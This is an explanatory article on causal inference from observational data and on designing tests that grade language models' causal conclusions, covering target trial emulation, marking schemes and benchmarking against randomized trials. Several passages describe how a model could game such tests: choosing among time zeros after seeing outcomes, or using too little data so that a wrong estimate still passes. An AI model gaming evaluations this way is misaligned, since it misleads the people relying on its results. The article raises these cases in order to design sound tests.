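# Testing whether language models draw trustworthy causal conclusions from observational data

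## What it takes to draw a causal conclusion without an experiment

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as whether a drug prevents deaths or a training scheme raises wages. The surest way to find out is a randomized trial, which assigns the treatment by chance. Most of the records that hospitals, insurers and governments hold are instead observational data, which describe what happened to people whose treatment was not assigned at random. The people who get a treatment usually differ from those who don't in ways that affect how they fare. Analysts can still draw causal conclusions from such records, but only by making assumptions, and it is often impossible to tell from the finished analysis that an assumption was wrong.

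Large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now often draw causal conclusions from observational data when they answer health questions, summarize studies and run statistical analyses. Anyone who wants to test those conclusions needs to know what makes a causal conclusion good, and most of that knowledge comes from epidemiology and statistics.

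### The same people under two treatments

A treatment has a causal effect on a patient if the patient's outcome with it would differ from the outcome without it. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024), a textbook widely used in epidemiology, starts from this definition. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so researchers generally can't observe the effect on an individual. They can instead try to estimate an average effect. For a drug, this could mean comparing the risk of death if everyone in a population had taken it with the risk if no one in that population had.

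An association compares people who took a drug with different people who did not, so it can differ from the drug's causal effect. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with 20 members of Zeus's family and a heart transplant that has no average effect on survival. Ten of the 20 would die if all of them had the operation, and 10 would die if none did. But the 13 who receive a heart are sicker to begin with, and 7 of them die, compared with 3 of the 7 who don't receive one. The raw death rates would therefore wrongly suggest that transplants raise the risk of death by about a quarter.

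Now suppose a coin flip decides who gets the heart. The flip is unrelated to how ill the patients are or to anything else about them, so the two groups should have the same risk of death if they got the same treatment. Epidemiologists call such groups exchangeable. Hernán and Robins illustrate this by supposing that the staff misread the instructions and treated the wrong group. The expected result would be the same, because the choice of which group to treat was arbitrary. The death rate in the treated group can therefore be used to estimate what the rate would have been if everyone had been treated.

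Assigning treatment by coin flip also balances characteristics that nobody measured or thought of, which is the main reason randomized trials are so trusted. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer for dental researchers, add that this balance is guaranteed only on average. A small trial can end up with unbalanced groups by chance, but the risk shrinks as the trial grows. They also list reasons why so many questions never get a trial. No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to smoke, and few participants would stick to an assigned habit for decades.

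### A drug that does nothing

Suppose there are 2,000 patients, 1,000 of them otherwise healthy and 1,000 seriously ill. Over a year, 5% of the healthy patients and 20% of the sick ones die. 800 of the healthy patients take a drug that has no effect, but only 200 of the sick ones do.

| | Took the drug | Deaths | Did not take it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
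| Sick | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 1,000 | 170 (17%) |

The death rate is 8% among the treated and 17% among the untreated, a risk ratio of 0.47. A useless drug therefore appears to cut mortality by more than half, even though the ratio within each row is exactly 1.0. This mixing of effects is called confounding, and it arises when something (here, illness) influences both who takes the treatment and who has the outcome.

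The cure is adjustment, which means comparing like with like and then averaging. The most transparent version is standardization. For each treatment, the analyst takes the death rate within each group and weights it by that group's share of the whole population:

risk if everyone took treatment *a* = sum over groups of (death rate among members of the group who took *a*) × (group's share of the population)

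With half the patients healthy and half sick, that gives 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5% under the drug, and the same 12.5% without it. The adjusted risk ratio is 1.0. Assigning treatment by coin flip would have given the same result, since it would have put about 500 healthy and 500 sick patients in each arm. Another common method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to patients who were less likely to get the treatment they got. Treated sick patients had a one-in-five chance of treatment, so each counts five times, while each treated healthy patient counts 1.25 times. The weighted deaths among treated patients come to 250 out of 2,000, again 12.5%.

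Adjustment of this kind recovers the causal effect only if three conditions hold. First, the treatment must be defined precisely enough that "taking the drug" means the same thing for every patient. Second, every group must include both patients who took the drug and patients who didn't. If no sick patient had taken it, the records would contain no information about how sick patients do on it. Third, within each group, any other factors that influenced who took the drug must be unrelated to patients' underlying risk of death. An analyst can check the second condition by counting the patients of each kind in every group, but the third is much harder to deal with.

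### Why more data does not help

Suppose the hospital never recorded who was ill. The analyst has only the bottom row of the table, which shows 80 deaths per 1,000 patients who took the drug and 170 per 1,000 who didn't. A useless drug that healthy people prefer would produce those figures, but so would an excellent drug, assigned by coin flip, that cuts mortality from 17% to 8%. The analyst can't tell from the remaining columns which explanation is correct.

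An effect is identifiable if an analyst could in principle compute it from the observed data under the stated assumptions. It is unidentifiable if several different values fit the data and the assumptions. This does not depend on sample size. With 2,000 patients, the usual 95% confidence interval around the misleading ratio of 0.47 runs from about 0.37 to 0.60. With 200,000 patients in the same proportions, it runs from 0.46 to 0.48. The true value is 1.0, so the extra data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* calls researchers in this position "precisely inaccurate".

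Collecting more variables helps only if they are the right ones. Even if the hospital starts recording illness, smoking, income, or something nobody has thought of may still distort the comparison. Hernán and Robins explain that no test can show that the list is complete, because it would require knowing how the treated patients would have fared without treatment, and those outcomes never happened. Bashir and colleagues make the same point with an imagined example in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. The finding holds up in large, representative samples and over years of repetition, but the explanation is social position, which affects both book-buying and teeth.

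An analyst may instead find an instrumental variable, which is something that nudges people towards treatment more or less at random and affects the outcome in no other way. But this method replaces one set of assumptions with another. An analyst can also work out how strong a cause missing from the analysis would have to be to explain the result away, which is useful but doesn't remove the bias.

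### When the sample itself creates the pattern

Confounding arises when two variables share a cause, and the usual remedy is to control for that cause. People can make the mistake of also controlling for a consequence the variables share, which can create a misleading association between them.

*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this bias with a selective school. If, for example, 100 of a town's 1,000 children are gifted academically, 100 are gifted at sport, and the two talents are unrelated, then 10 children have both. The school admits any child with either talent, 190 in all. Among the 100 academically gifted pupils, 10% are also gifted at sport, compared with all of the other 90, who were admitted for sport. The talents therefore look strongly opposed within the school, even though they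 are unrelated in the town.

Selection bias is distortion that arises when entry into the study or the analysis depends on treatment and outcome, or on their causes. Griffith and colleagues give a simplified example from early COVID-19 research in Britain, in which only frontline health workers and patients ill enough for hospital could get a test. A study of tested people would then include mild cases only among health workers. Working in a hospital would therefore seem to protect against severe COVID-19, even if heavier exposure to the virus made the disease worse.

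Randomization does not rule out this bias, because people can drop out of a trial after they are assigned to a treatment. An analyst can also introduce it into a representative sample by adjusting for a variable that the treatment and the outcome both affect. Analysts should therefore adjust for common causes but not common effects, rather than for every available variable. Telling the two apart takes knowledge of the subject, because the data do not come labeled as one or the other. The bias is often small in practice, but according to *Collider stratification bias II*, it can be large enough to reverse the apparent direction of an effect.

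### Saying exactly what is to be measured

The size of a drug's effect usually depends on how the outcome is defined. Hernán and Robins imagine two investigators with the same trial of antibiotics for elderly people with plague. One reports that the drugs cut the risk of death by 95%, and the other reports that they have no effect. Both are right, because the first measured the risk of dying within a year and the second measured it over 100 years.

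A study's estimand is the exact causal quantity it sets out to measure. Its definition specifies the population, the treatments compared, the outcome and the time span. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, urge researchers to define the estimand without reference to any statistical model before asking which assumptions connect it to the data.

The choice of estimand can change which answer a test should mark correct. If the drug in the example instead halved deaths among the sick, from 20% to 10%, and still did nothing for the healthy, it would lower mortality by an average of 5 percentage points across all 2,000 patients. Across the 1,000 who took it, most of them healthy, the average reduction would be 2 points. A test with 5 in its answer key would mark 2 wrong, even though 2 correctly answers another reasonable question. The test therefore has to either state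 the estimand or grade the model on stating one.

### Three jobs for a model

Language models run into these problems in three kinds of work, and each leaves different evidence for a grader.

One task is to answer a causal question from a description, without any data, so a grader can judge only the model's reasoning. In *Large Language Models as Co-Pilots for Causal Inference in Medical Studies*, Alaa, Phillips and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, what question a study of hormone therapy and heart disease should address. GPT-4 reasoned soundly when given hints about possible biases but gave generic replies without them.

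Another job is reporting a published study, where the model can misinterpret numbers that someone else has produced. The same researchers gave GPT-4 the full text of a paper that linked statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, to lower cancer risk. They asked it about immortal time bias, a flaw that credits treated patients with the time they had to survive in order to be treated. GPT-4 identified the paper's definition of statin use as the likely source of the bias. That is plausible, but the researchers had told it which flaw to look for.

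The most demanding job is analysing a dataset. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark for models that work as agents (in steps, with tools such as code), divides this job into five parts. The analyst interprets a description of the setting, reasons about what causes what, inspects the data, decides what is identifiable, and then either estimates the quantity or declines. Sometimes an experiment supplies the right answer. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026), from a team at Netflix, gave an agent only the observational data on a job-training scheme and scored its estimate against the $1,794 gain in earnings found by an experiment.

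A fluent answer is not good evidence of a correct one in any of these jobs. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used made-up data on a drink and people's health. The drink helped in one version of the data and harmed in another, and each version was presented under two brand names, "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar", which made four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the brand name every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. Each model therefore got two of the four cases right, which is what guessing would get on average, but any one of those correct answers would have looked like competence on its own. Newer models have since replaced all three, but any test still has to allow for the possibility that a model gives the correct answer without drawing it from the data.

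### What "trustworthy" requires

A causal conclusion can fail at several points, and a model's success at one is weak evidence that it will succeed at the others. On the CausalDS items that Leban and colleagues marked simply right or wrong, GPT-5.5 passed 81% and Kimi K3 passed 67%. Kimi K3 did better on numerical answers, where GPT-5.5's pooled error score was nearly three times as large as Kimi K3's. It therefore makes sense to consider six requirements separately.

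1. A well-posed question. "Does the drug work?" is not one until somebody fixes the estimand.
2. A sound design: whom to compare, when the clock starts (time zero), what to adjust for and what to leave alone.
3. A correct estimate. For the useless drug that means a ratio near 1.0. A model can choose the right design and then lose the answer to a coding slip, or reach the right number by a bad route.
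4. Honest uncertainty. A confidence interval covers chance error only, which is how 0.46 to 0.48 could be so far from the truth. The reader also needs to know which assumption might fail. A stock line about "possible confounding" doesn't count for much, since it applies to every observational study ever done; Hernán and Robins expect a critic to name the suspected common cause.
5. Wording no stronger than the evidence. "Patients who took the drug died less often" is true of the table above, and "the drug saves lives" is false. Retreating to the word "association" is no cure-all, however. Bashir and colleagues complain that researchers adjust for confounders, which makes sense only if they are after a cause, and then describe their aim as merely associational.
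6. Abstention where no answer is possible. If nobody recorded illness and nothing can stand in for it, the right response is to decline, and preferably to name the missing record. A model could score perfectly on such cases by declining every time, so Leban and colleagues also fail a model that abstains when the effect is identifiable.

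## Writing the target trial and grading a model's study design against it

An analyst can ruin a causal study before running any code, by comparing the wrong people or starting follow-up at the wrong time. These mistakes appear in the study plan, so a grader can check for them before there is an estimate. One common way to write the plan is target trial emulation, in which the analyst writes the protocol of the randomized trial they would have run if they could, then imitates it with observational data.

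In *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, Hernán and Robins (2016) divided the protocol into seven parts: eligibility, treatment strategies, assignment, follow-up, outcome, causal contrast and analysis plan. Their example is a trial of how estrogen plus progestin, a hormone therapy for women after menopause, affects the five-year risk of breast cancer. They imagine emulating this trial with a large database of insurance claims.

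### What goes wrong in each part

Eligibility criteria define who could join the trial. The hormone trial would take women within five years of menopause who have never had cancer and have not used hormones for two years. A recruiter could check all of these criteria on the day a woman joins. A bad answer relies on something that happens later, such as "women who used the therapy at some point during follow-up", which introduces selection bias. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compared replacing one knee with replacing both, but included only patients who supplied follow-up data 12 months after surgery. If the operation affected who replied, and patients in lasting pain were less likely to reply, the comparison was biased.

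The treatment strategies have to be ones a trial could assign. In the hormone trial, one group never starts the therapy, and the other starts at once and continues unless a blood clot, heart attack or cancer gives a reason to stop. "High body weight" doesn't qualify, because nobody can assign a weight. As the tutorial *Target trial emulation* explains, the researcher has to name a diet, a drug or an operation instead.

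A more tempting mistake is to compare current users of a drug with people who never used it. Suppose a drug kills 5% of users in their first year and is harmless after that. A study that recruits people two years into treatment will find no harm, because it can't include anyone the drug killed. Epidemiologists call this prevalent user bias. Hernán and Robins think it may help explain why observational studies missed an early rise in heart disease among women who started hormone therapy.

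Because an emulation can't assign treatment at random, it has to group people by their treatment at the start and adjust for the reasons they had it, which the protocol must name. A stock list ("age, sex, comorbidities") leaves confounding in place if it omits the real reasons for treatment, and adjusting for common effects of treatment and outcome adds selection bias. Hernán and Robins warn that confounding can be especially serious when the comparison group gets no treatment rather than another drug. The model's design also can't imitate a placebo and shouldn't claim to, since the patients and doctors in the records usually knew who was taking what.

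When the outcome is a "breast cancer" code in a claims database, the code might mean that a doctor diagnosed cancer, or only that the doctor suspected it and ordered a test. A bad answer treats every code as a confirmed diagnosis, which introduces measurement error. Doctors may also look harder for cancer in women on hormones, which would raise the number of diagnoses even if the therapy had no biological effect. Deaths from an independent registry don't have this problem.

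The causal contrast is the comparison the trial would make. The intention-to-treat effect compares people by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it. The per-protocol effect is the effect the treatment would have if everyone kept to their assignment. If most patients stop taking a drug after a few weeks, the intention-to-treat effect could be close to zero even though the drug works in people who keep taking it. A model's estimand is incomplete if the model doesn't specify which of the two effects it is estimating.

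The analysis plan has to match that choice. A plan for a per-protocol effect should adjust for the changing factors that predict whether patients stop treatment. Simply dropping patients when they stop can introduce selection bias again, because those who stop may be the ones who feel worst, and the patients who remain then look healthier than they should. If earlier treatment affected the factors being adjusted for, ordinary regression generally fails and the analyst needs a method such as inverse probability weighting.

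### Time zero and the patients who could not die

Follow-up in the hormone trial ends at a breast cancer diagnosis, death, loss of contact or five years, whichever comes first. The start of follow-up, called time zero, causes far more problems. In a trial, patients qualify, get their assignment and begin follow-up at almost the same time. In medical records these events happen at different times, and the analyst has to align them. Hansford and colleagues cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from failing to do this correctly.

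In a hypothetical study of 1,000 patients, half are due to start a useless drug at month six, and 20% of the patients alive at the start of each half-year die during it. By month six, 200 patients have died, including 100 who were due to start the drug. Of the survivors, 400 start it and 400 don't, and 80 in each group die by the end of the year.

Suppose an analyst sorts the patients by whether they ever took the drug. The 100 who died waiting count as never-users, so the analyst finds 80 deaths among 400 users and 280 among 600 never-users. The drug seems to cut mortality from 47% to 20%, but the comparison has immortal time bias. No user could have died in the first six months, because a patient who died then never became a user.

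| How the analyst counts | Drug | No drug | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever-users and never-users, whole year | 80 of 400 (20%) | 280 of 600 (47%) | 0.43 |
| Six months each, users from month six and never-users from day one | 80 of 400 (20%) | 200 of 600 (33%) | 0.60 |
| Survivors at month six, next six months | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Two copies of each patient, whole year | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 1.00 |

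The second row fixes only part of the problem, and a grader could easily miss what remains. Each user's follow-up now starts at the first dose, which looks right, but the never-users still include everyone who died before getting a first dose. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* warns that eligibility, assignment and time zero have to line up across the whole cohort, not just within each group.

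The last row uses a method called cloning. The analyst makes two copies of every patient, assigning one to "start at month six" and the other to "never start". The 200 early deaths are counted under both strategies. At month six, a copy leaves the analysis if its patient doesn't follow the assigned strategy, and the survivors' remaining copies count double to make up for the missing ones. Doubling works here because half the survivors start the drug, regardless of their health. In real data, the weights would have to reflect how likely each patient was to start.

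The bias can be just as large in practice. Hansford and colleagues describe work by Kuehne and colleagues, who analysed a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in several ways. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of treated and untreated patients over time, was 0.56 in an analysis with immortal time, which would suggest a large benefit. In an analysis that copied the design of a real trial, it was 1.12, which was compatible with no effect and with the trial's result.

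A study's definition of treatment can also create immortal time. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016), in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, imagine a study of aspirin and survival after colon cancer surgery that counts people as users only if they fill three prescriptions. If that takes a year, every "user" has by definition survived at least a year. The study would also be biased if it started follow-up at cancer diagnosis but included only people still alive a month after surgery.

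### Turning the protocol into a marking scheme

The TARGET statement is a good source of items for a grader to check. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues developed this 21-item checklist with a panel of experts and published it in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* in September 2025. It sets the trial the researchers would have liked to run beside what they did with the data, so a grader could give one mark for each cell below.

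| Part | The trial | The data |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Who could join | Codes that identify these people, and any poor matches |
| Treatment strategies | Dose, duration, deadline for starting, valid reasons to stop | Records that show who started and who continued |
| Assignment | Random, with patients aware of their treatment | The rule that sorts people into groups at time zero |
| Follow-up | Starts at assignment, with a stated end | Time zero for treated and untreated people alike |
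| Outcome | What it is, and when and how doctors measure it | Codes or registry, and any check of their accuracy |
| Causal contrast | Intention-to-treat or per-protocol, as a ratio or a difference | The nearest equivalent in the records |
| Assumptions | What must hold if people drop out or stop treatment | Named confounders, with reasons, and how the data record them |
| Analysis | Method, and treatment of missing data | Changes needed without randomization, and checks on doubtful choices |

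These 16 marks measure completeness, which is not the same as quality. "We followed patients from diagnosis and counted as treated anyone who later filled three prescriptions" is admirably clear and describes a worthless study. Cashin and colleagues themselves note that they did not design TARGET as a tool for assessing bias. The grader therefore needs a separate list of fatal errors, meaning errors that spoil the answer however good the rest of the plan is:

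- The plan uses information from after time zero to decide who is in the study or which group they belong to.
- It compares current users with never-users to find out whether people should start a drug. (Current users are the right people to study if the question is whether to stop.)
- It omits a major confounder that the dataset contains, or adjusts for a consequence of treatment as if it were a confounder. Experts should list both kinds of variable before grading begins.
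- It goes ahead when the data cannot support the question. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, give examples, including records that lack key confounders throughout and treatments with no meaningful time zero.

A design with any of these errors should fail, whatever its total score. Otherwise a model could make up for immortal time bias by carefully describing its billing codes. A design with a vague dose or an unchecked outcome code should usually lose only a mark, unless the outcome is so badly recorded that the estimate is meaningless.

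Many questions have several good designs. Hernán and colleagues imagine a woman who qualifies for a hormone trial in each of 120 months before she develops breast cancer. An analyst could start her follow-up in the first of those months or a random one, or treat every month as the start of a new trial and correct the margin of error for counting her repeatedly. All three designs are valid, but they may give different estimates because they study somewhat different mixes of women. The last two rows of the table of deaths also differ because one gives the risk over six months among survivors (20%) and the other gives the risk over the whole year (36%). A grader should therefore check whether the design has the right properties and whether the model has correctly stated the question the design answers, rather than whether the design matches a single reference.

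The model also must commit to its protocol before it sees the outcomes. An agent with the full dataset could try three time zeros, keep the most striking result and write a protocol to fit. A two-stage test prevents this. The model first gets a description of the data, the list of variables and the records of treatment and patient characteristics up to time zero, without columns that reveal the outcome, such as the date of a patient's last visit. It can revise its plan at this stage, since Hernán and Robins expect researchers to learn by trial and error which trials their data can support. The examiner then saves the protocol and releases the outcomes. The model must give a reason for any later change, and the examiner grades the change separately.

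Human researchers often fall short of this standard. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* (Hansford, Cashin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 medical studies that set out to emulate a target trial. Only 44% described both the trial's protocol and how they emulated it. While 97% gave eligibility criteria, only 73% stated a causal contrast, and 10% reported registering the study in advance. A newer review, *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data*, found that 38% of 47 emulations did not specify the target trial's protocol. Matching the average published paper is therefore not enough for a model, and a model that has learned from such papers may make the same omissions.

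### How models have done so far

In 2024, Alaa and colleagues proposed that language models do this checking themselves, as "co-pilots" that catch design flaws before researchers run a study. Besides the hormone and statin examples, they showed GPT-4 a graph from an observational study of Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug. The curves for treated and untreated patients separated on the first day, although the drug takes a few days to work. GPT-4 flagged possible confounding, but again the researchers had told it how to examine the graph. They also noted that no benchmark for medical study design existed, and that GPT-4 might have been repeating criticisms of these well-known studies from its training data.

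These examples show that the wording of a test matters a great deal. Asking "Does this study have immortal time bias?" tests whether a model can recognize a flaw that someone else has suspected. Asking it to design or review the study, with no mention of bias, is closer to what a researcher needs. The test should also include sound studies, because otherwise a model that reports immortal time bias in every study will score very well.

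Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, compared models' answers with 46 real protocols for studies using health records. On one set of European protocols, GPT-4o's median relevance score was 4 out of 5 on eight of nine questions, on topics such as eligibility, follow-up and confounders. The models did much worse at translating the plan into medical codes, where the best agreement with the experts' codes was 28.6%, by DeepSeek-R1 on one coding system. Both models are now old, but the gap is a good reason to mark the two columns of the table separately. The study is weaker evidence about causal design, because 33 of the 46 protocols described how people use drugs or how common diseases are.

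Zhang and colleagues also suspected that early mistakes carried over into later answers when the model worked step by step. A grader can handle this as a mathematics examiner would, by deducting marks for the original mistake only once and then checking whether the later steps follow from it.

The largest of these tests comes from social policy. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *InterveneBench*, collected 744 published studies of policies such as tax reforms and health insurance. They gave models the background to each policy and asked for a study design, without supplying a dataset or a diagram of causes. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared each design with the published one and gave up to 45 points:

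| What the grader compared | Points |
|---|---|
| Statistical method (all or nothing) | 10 |
| Definition of the policy variable | 10 |
| Treated and comparison groups | 10 |
| Control variables | 5 |
| Outcome | 5 |
| Reasoning and interpretation | 5 |

The main results cover 74 studies published in 2025, which Shi and colleagues set aside to reduce the chance that models had been trained on them. GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score of the 12 models tested, 0.578 on a scale from 0 to 1. It chose the published method 49.3% of the time. Adding a team of agents with separate roles, such as designer and critic, raised its overall score to 0.665. GPT-5.1 scored 0.746 by itself on the 670 older studies, probably because it had memorized some of them. It may also have been trained on drafts of some 2025 studies, since social scientists often circulate drafts years before publication.

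The 49.3% is even less impressive than it sounds, because 42 of the 74 studies used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that didn't. A program that always chose this method would have scored 57%, higher than any of the 12 models scored without the team of agents.

However, a mismatch with the published method is not always a mistake. Researchers can often study a policy in more than one way, and a sound alternative gets no points for method here, so the benchmark doesn't measure how many designs were good. The total score, by contrast, can be too lenient. A design with an unsuitable method could still earn 35 of the 45 points, or 0.78, which is more than any system scored on the 2025 studies. Adding up points is reasonable for measuring resemblance to a published paper, but a test of trustworthiness needs to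 fail a design outright for some errors.

### A perfect protocol can still be confounded

A model could get all 16 marks, make no detectable fatal error and still reach a badly wrong conclusion. The useless drug that healthy patients preferred would still appear to save lives if illness affected treatment in a way that neither the records nor the experts' list captured. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that even the word "emulation" overstates what the method can do, because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding.

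A model could earn extra credit by including in its protocol some checks that Hernán and Robins suggest. One is to repeat the analysis with an outcome the treatment shouldn't affect, such as pneumonia in the hormone study. If hormones seem to prevent pneumonia, the women who took them were probably healthier to begin with. Another is to emulate the reverse trial, in which current users either stop or continue. If starting the therapy and stopping it both appear to lower the risk of breast cancer, at least one of the comparisons is probably unfair. These checks can expose some confounding but can't rule it out. If a real trial exists, comparing the estimate with its result is a more direct test.

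## How far randomized trial results can serve as the answer key

An examiner can use a completed trial as an answer key by giving a model a set of patient records, asking for the effect that the trial measured, and comparing the model's estimate with the trial's result. Epidemiologists test their own methods this way and call it benchmarking against a reference trial. Lu and Wang, in *Benchmarking Observational Studies Against Randomized Trial Evidence*, describe benchmarking as a check on the data and the design before researchers turn to questions that no trial has answered.

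Even careful researchers with good observational data often fail to reproduce a trial's estimate. It would be unfair to hold a model to a higher standard, so evaluators first need to know how often researchers succeed and why they fail.

### Thirty-two trials repeated with insurance claims

The best-known attempt is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes how the team imitated 32 drug trials, each with records from up to three American insurance databases. They compared people starting one drug with people starting another, after matching them on more than 100 characteristics recorded before treatment. When a trial had used a placebo, they substituted a drug that should have had no effect on the outcome. They registered every protocol before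 checking how patients on each drug had fared.

Matching brought the estimate from claims data much closer to the trial result. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular outcomes was 0.87. The claims data gave 0.57 before matching, which implies a much larger benefit, and 0.82 after matching.

The correlation between the trial results and the emulations was 0.82 across all trials, where 1 would mean the pairs fell on a straight line. It was 0.93 in the 16 trials that the team could emulate closely and 0.53 in the other 16. These are good results, but the team had picked trials that looked feasible with claims data, and it defined "close" only after doing the emulations. The correlation also ranged from 0.44 to 0.86 when the team removed one or two outlying trials.

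Correlation is a poor way to grade a model because a model that estimated every drug to be twice as effective as it was could still have a correlation of 1 with the trial results. An examiner needs a way to decide whether a single answer matches a single trial.

### What counts as a match

Researchers commonly use four measures, and they don't always agree with each other.

- The standardized difference is the gap between the two results divided by the uncertainty in that gap. For hazard ratios, it is (log of trial ratio − log of emulation ratio) ÷ √(trial standard error² + emulation standard error²). A value between −1.96 and 1.96 passes, because chance could plausibly explain a gap of that size.
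- Estimate agreement requires the emulation's estimate to fall inside the trial's 95% confidence interval.
- Significance agreement requires both studies to find a significant effect in the same direction, or neither to find one. A hazard ratio is significant if its interval excludes 1.
- The ratio of ratios is the emulation's hazard ratio divided by the trial's. A perfect match gives 1.

Suppose a trial finds a hazard ratio of 0.80, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.91, and a model's emulation gives 0.92, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.03. The log hazard ratios differ by 0.14 and their standard errors are about 0.067 and 0.058, so the standardized difference is about 1.6 in absolute value and the model passes on that measure. But 0.92 lies just outside the trial's interval, and the trial's result is significant while the model's isn't. The ratio of the two hazard ratios is 1.15, which could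 be seen as a modest error or as the loss of more than half the drug's benefit, since the estimated reduction in hazard falls from 20% to 8%.

Real cases conflict in the same way. The last three rows below come from RCT-DUPLICATE:

| | Trial | Emulation | Standardized difference | Estimate agreement | Significance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.80 (0.70–0.91) | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | 1.6, pass | Fail | Fail |
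| PLATO (heart drug) | 0.84 (0.77–0.92) | 0.92 (0.83–1.02) | 1.3, pass | Pass, barely | Fail |
| DECLARE (diabetes drug) | 0.83 (0.73–0.95) | 0.69 (0.59–0.81) | 1.8, pass | Fail | Pass |
| DAPA-CKD (kidney drug) | 0.61 (0.51–0.72) | 0.80 (0.52–1.26) | 1.1, pass | Fail | Fail |

Even a flawless analyst wouldn't score 100% on these measures. If researchers ran the same trial twice with the same number of patients, the two results would pass the standardized difference test 95% of the time. The second estimate would fall inside the first trial's 95% confidence interval (estimate agreement) only about 83% of the time, because both estimates vary by chance. If each trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it 64% of the time and both would miss it 4% of the time, so they would agree on significance only 68% of the time. RCT-DUPLICATE's close emulations scored 88% on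 the standardized difference, 88% on estimate agreement and 75% on full significance agreement, not far from what a second trial might achieve.

Significance agreement also takes no direct account of effect size, as Köppe, Micheloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations*. With enough patients, hazard ratios of 0.60 and 0.95 can both be significant, although the first drug would be a breakthrough and the second barely worth taking. They propose a "sceptical p-value", under which a large emulation needs a more convincing result than a small one. It led to broadly similar conclusions on 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs, so one still needs to look at the estimates themselves.

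### Why a vague answer passes so easily

The DAPA-CKD emulation passes on the standardized difference only because it was so imprecise. If its interval had been as narrow as the trial's, the same estimate of 0.80 would have given a standardized difference of about 2.2 and failed.

A model could exploit this, deliberately or not, by using too little data. In the invented trial, the drug cut the risk by 20%. Suppose a model throws away most of the data and reports that the drug raises the risk by 50% (a risk ratio of 1.5, with an interval from 0.75 to 3.0). The standardized difference is 1.7, so the model passes. If it had used all the data and reported the same wrong estimate with a narrow interval, it would have failed. RCT-DUPLICATE guarded against this by requiring each emulation to have at least as much statistical power as the trial.

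A trial's estimate can be too imprecise to distinguish a good analysis from a bad one. PRONOUNCE compared the cardiovascular safety of two prostate cancer drugs and found a hazard ratio of 1.28, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 2.79. A model could report that one drug cut the risk by 40% or that it doubled the risk, and either answer would fall inside the interval.

PRONOUNCE was one of only two trials whose results RCT-DUPLICATE predicted before they were public. The emulation's estimate of 1.35 passed every measure, but almost any other estimate would have passed too. The prediction for CAROLINA, a diabetes trial, was better evidence. The emulation gave 0.91, and the trial later reported 0.98, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.14.

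*Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* describes a similar prediction for a Swedish trial of beta-blockers after a heart attack. The researchers estimated that the drugs would cut the five-year risk of death or another heart attack by 0.8 percentage points. Their interval ran from a reduction of 4.5 points to an increase of 2.8, so the trial could have found a useful benefit, no effect or some harm and still counted as agreeing with the prediction.

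### A wider set of trials

RCT-DUPLICATE used insurance claims to emulate drug trials that its team picked for feasibility. A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, *BMJ*, May 2026), collected 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. (The lead author is Canlong Wang, not the Shirley Wang who led RCT-DUPLICATE.) Drugs account for 93% of the pairs, and claims data for about half.

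They counted 62 of the pairs as close emulations. To qualify, a pair needed a reasonable match for the trial's comparison treatment and outcome and had to be free of certain design problems, such as treatment that began in hospital. The figures below for the other 44 pairs were calculated by subtraction.

| | All 106 pairs | 62 close emulations | Other 44 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.83 | – |
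| Standardized difference passes | 79% | 87% | 68% |
| Estimate agreement | 69% | 79% | 55% |
| Full significance agreement | 50% | 58% | 39% |

The average ratio of ratios was 0.97, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.03, so the emulations showed no clear overall tendency to make treatments look better or worse than the trials did. But large errors in opposite directions can average out to a value near 1. Only 59% of the emulations came within 20% of the trial's ratio, and 17% had a ratio of ratios outside the much wider range of 0.70 to 1.43.

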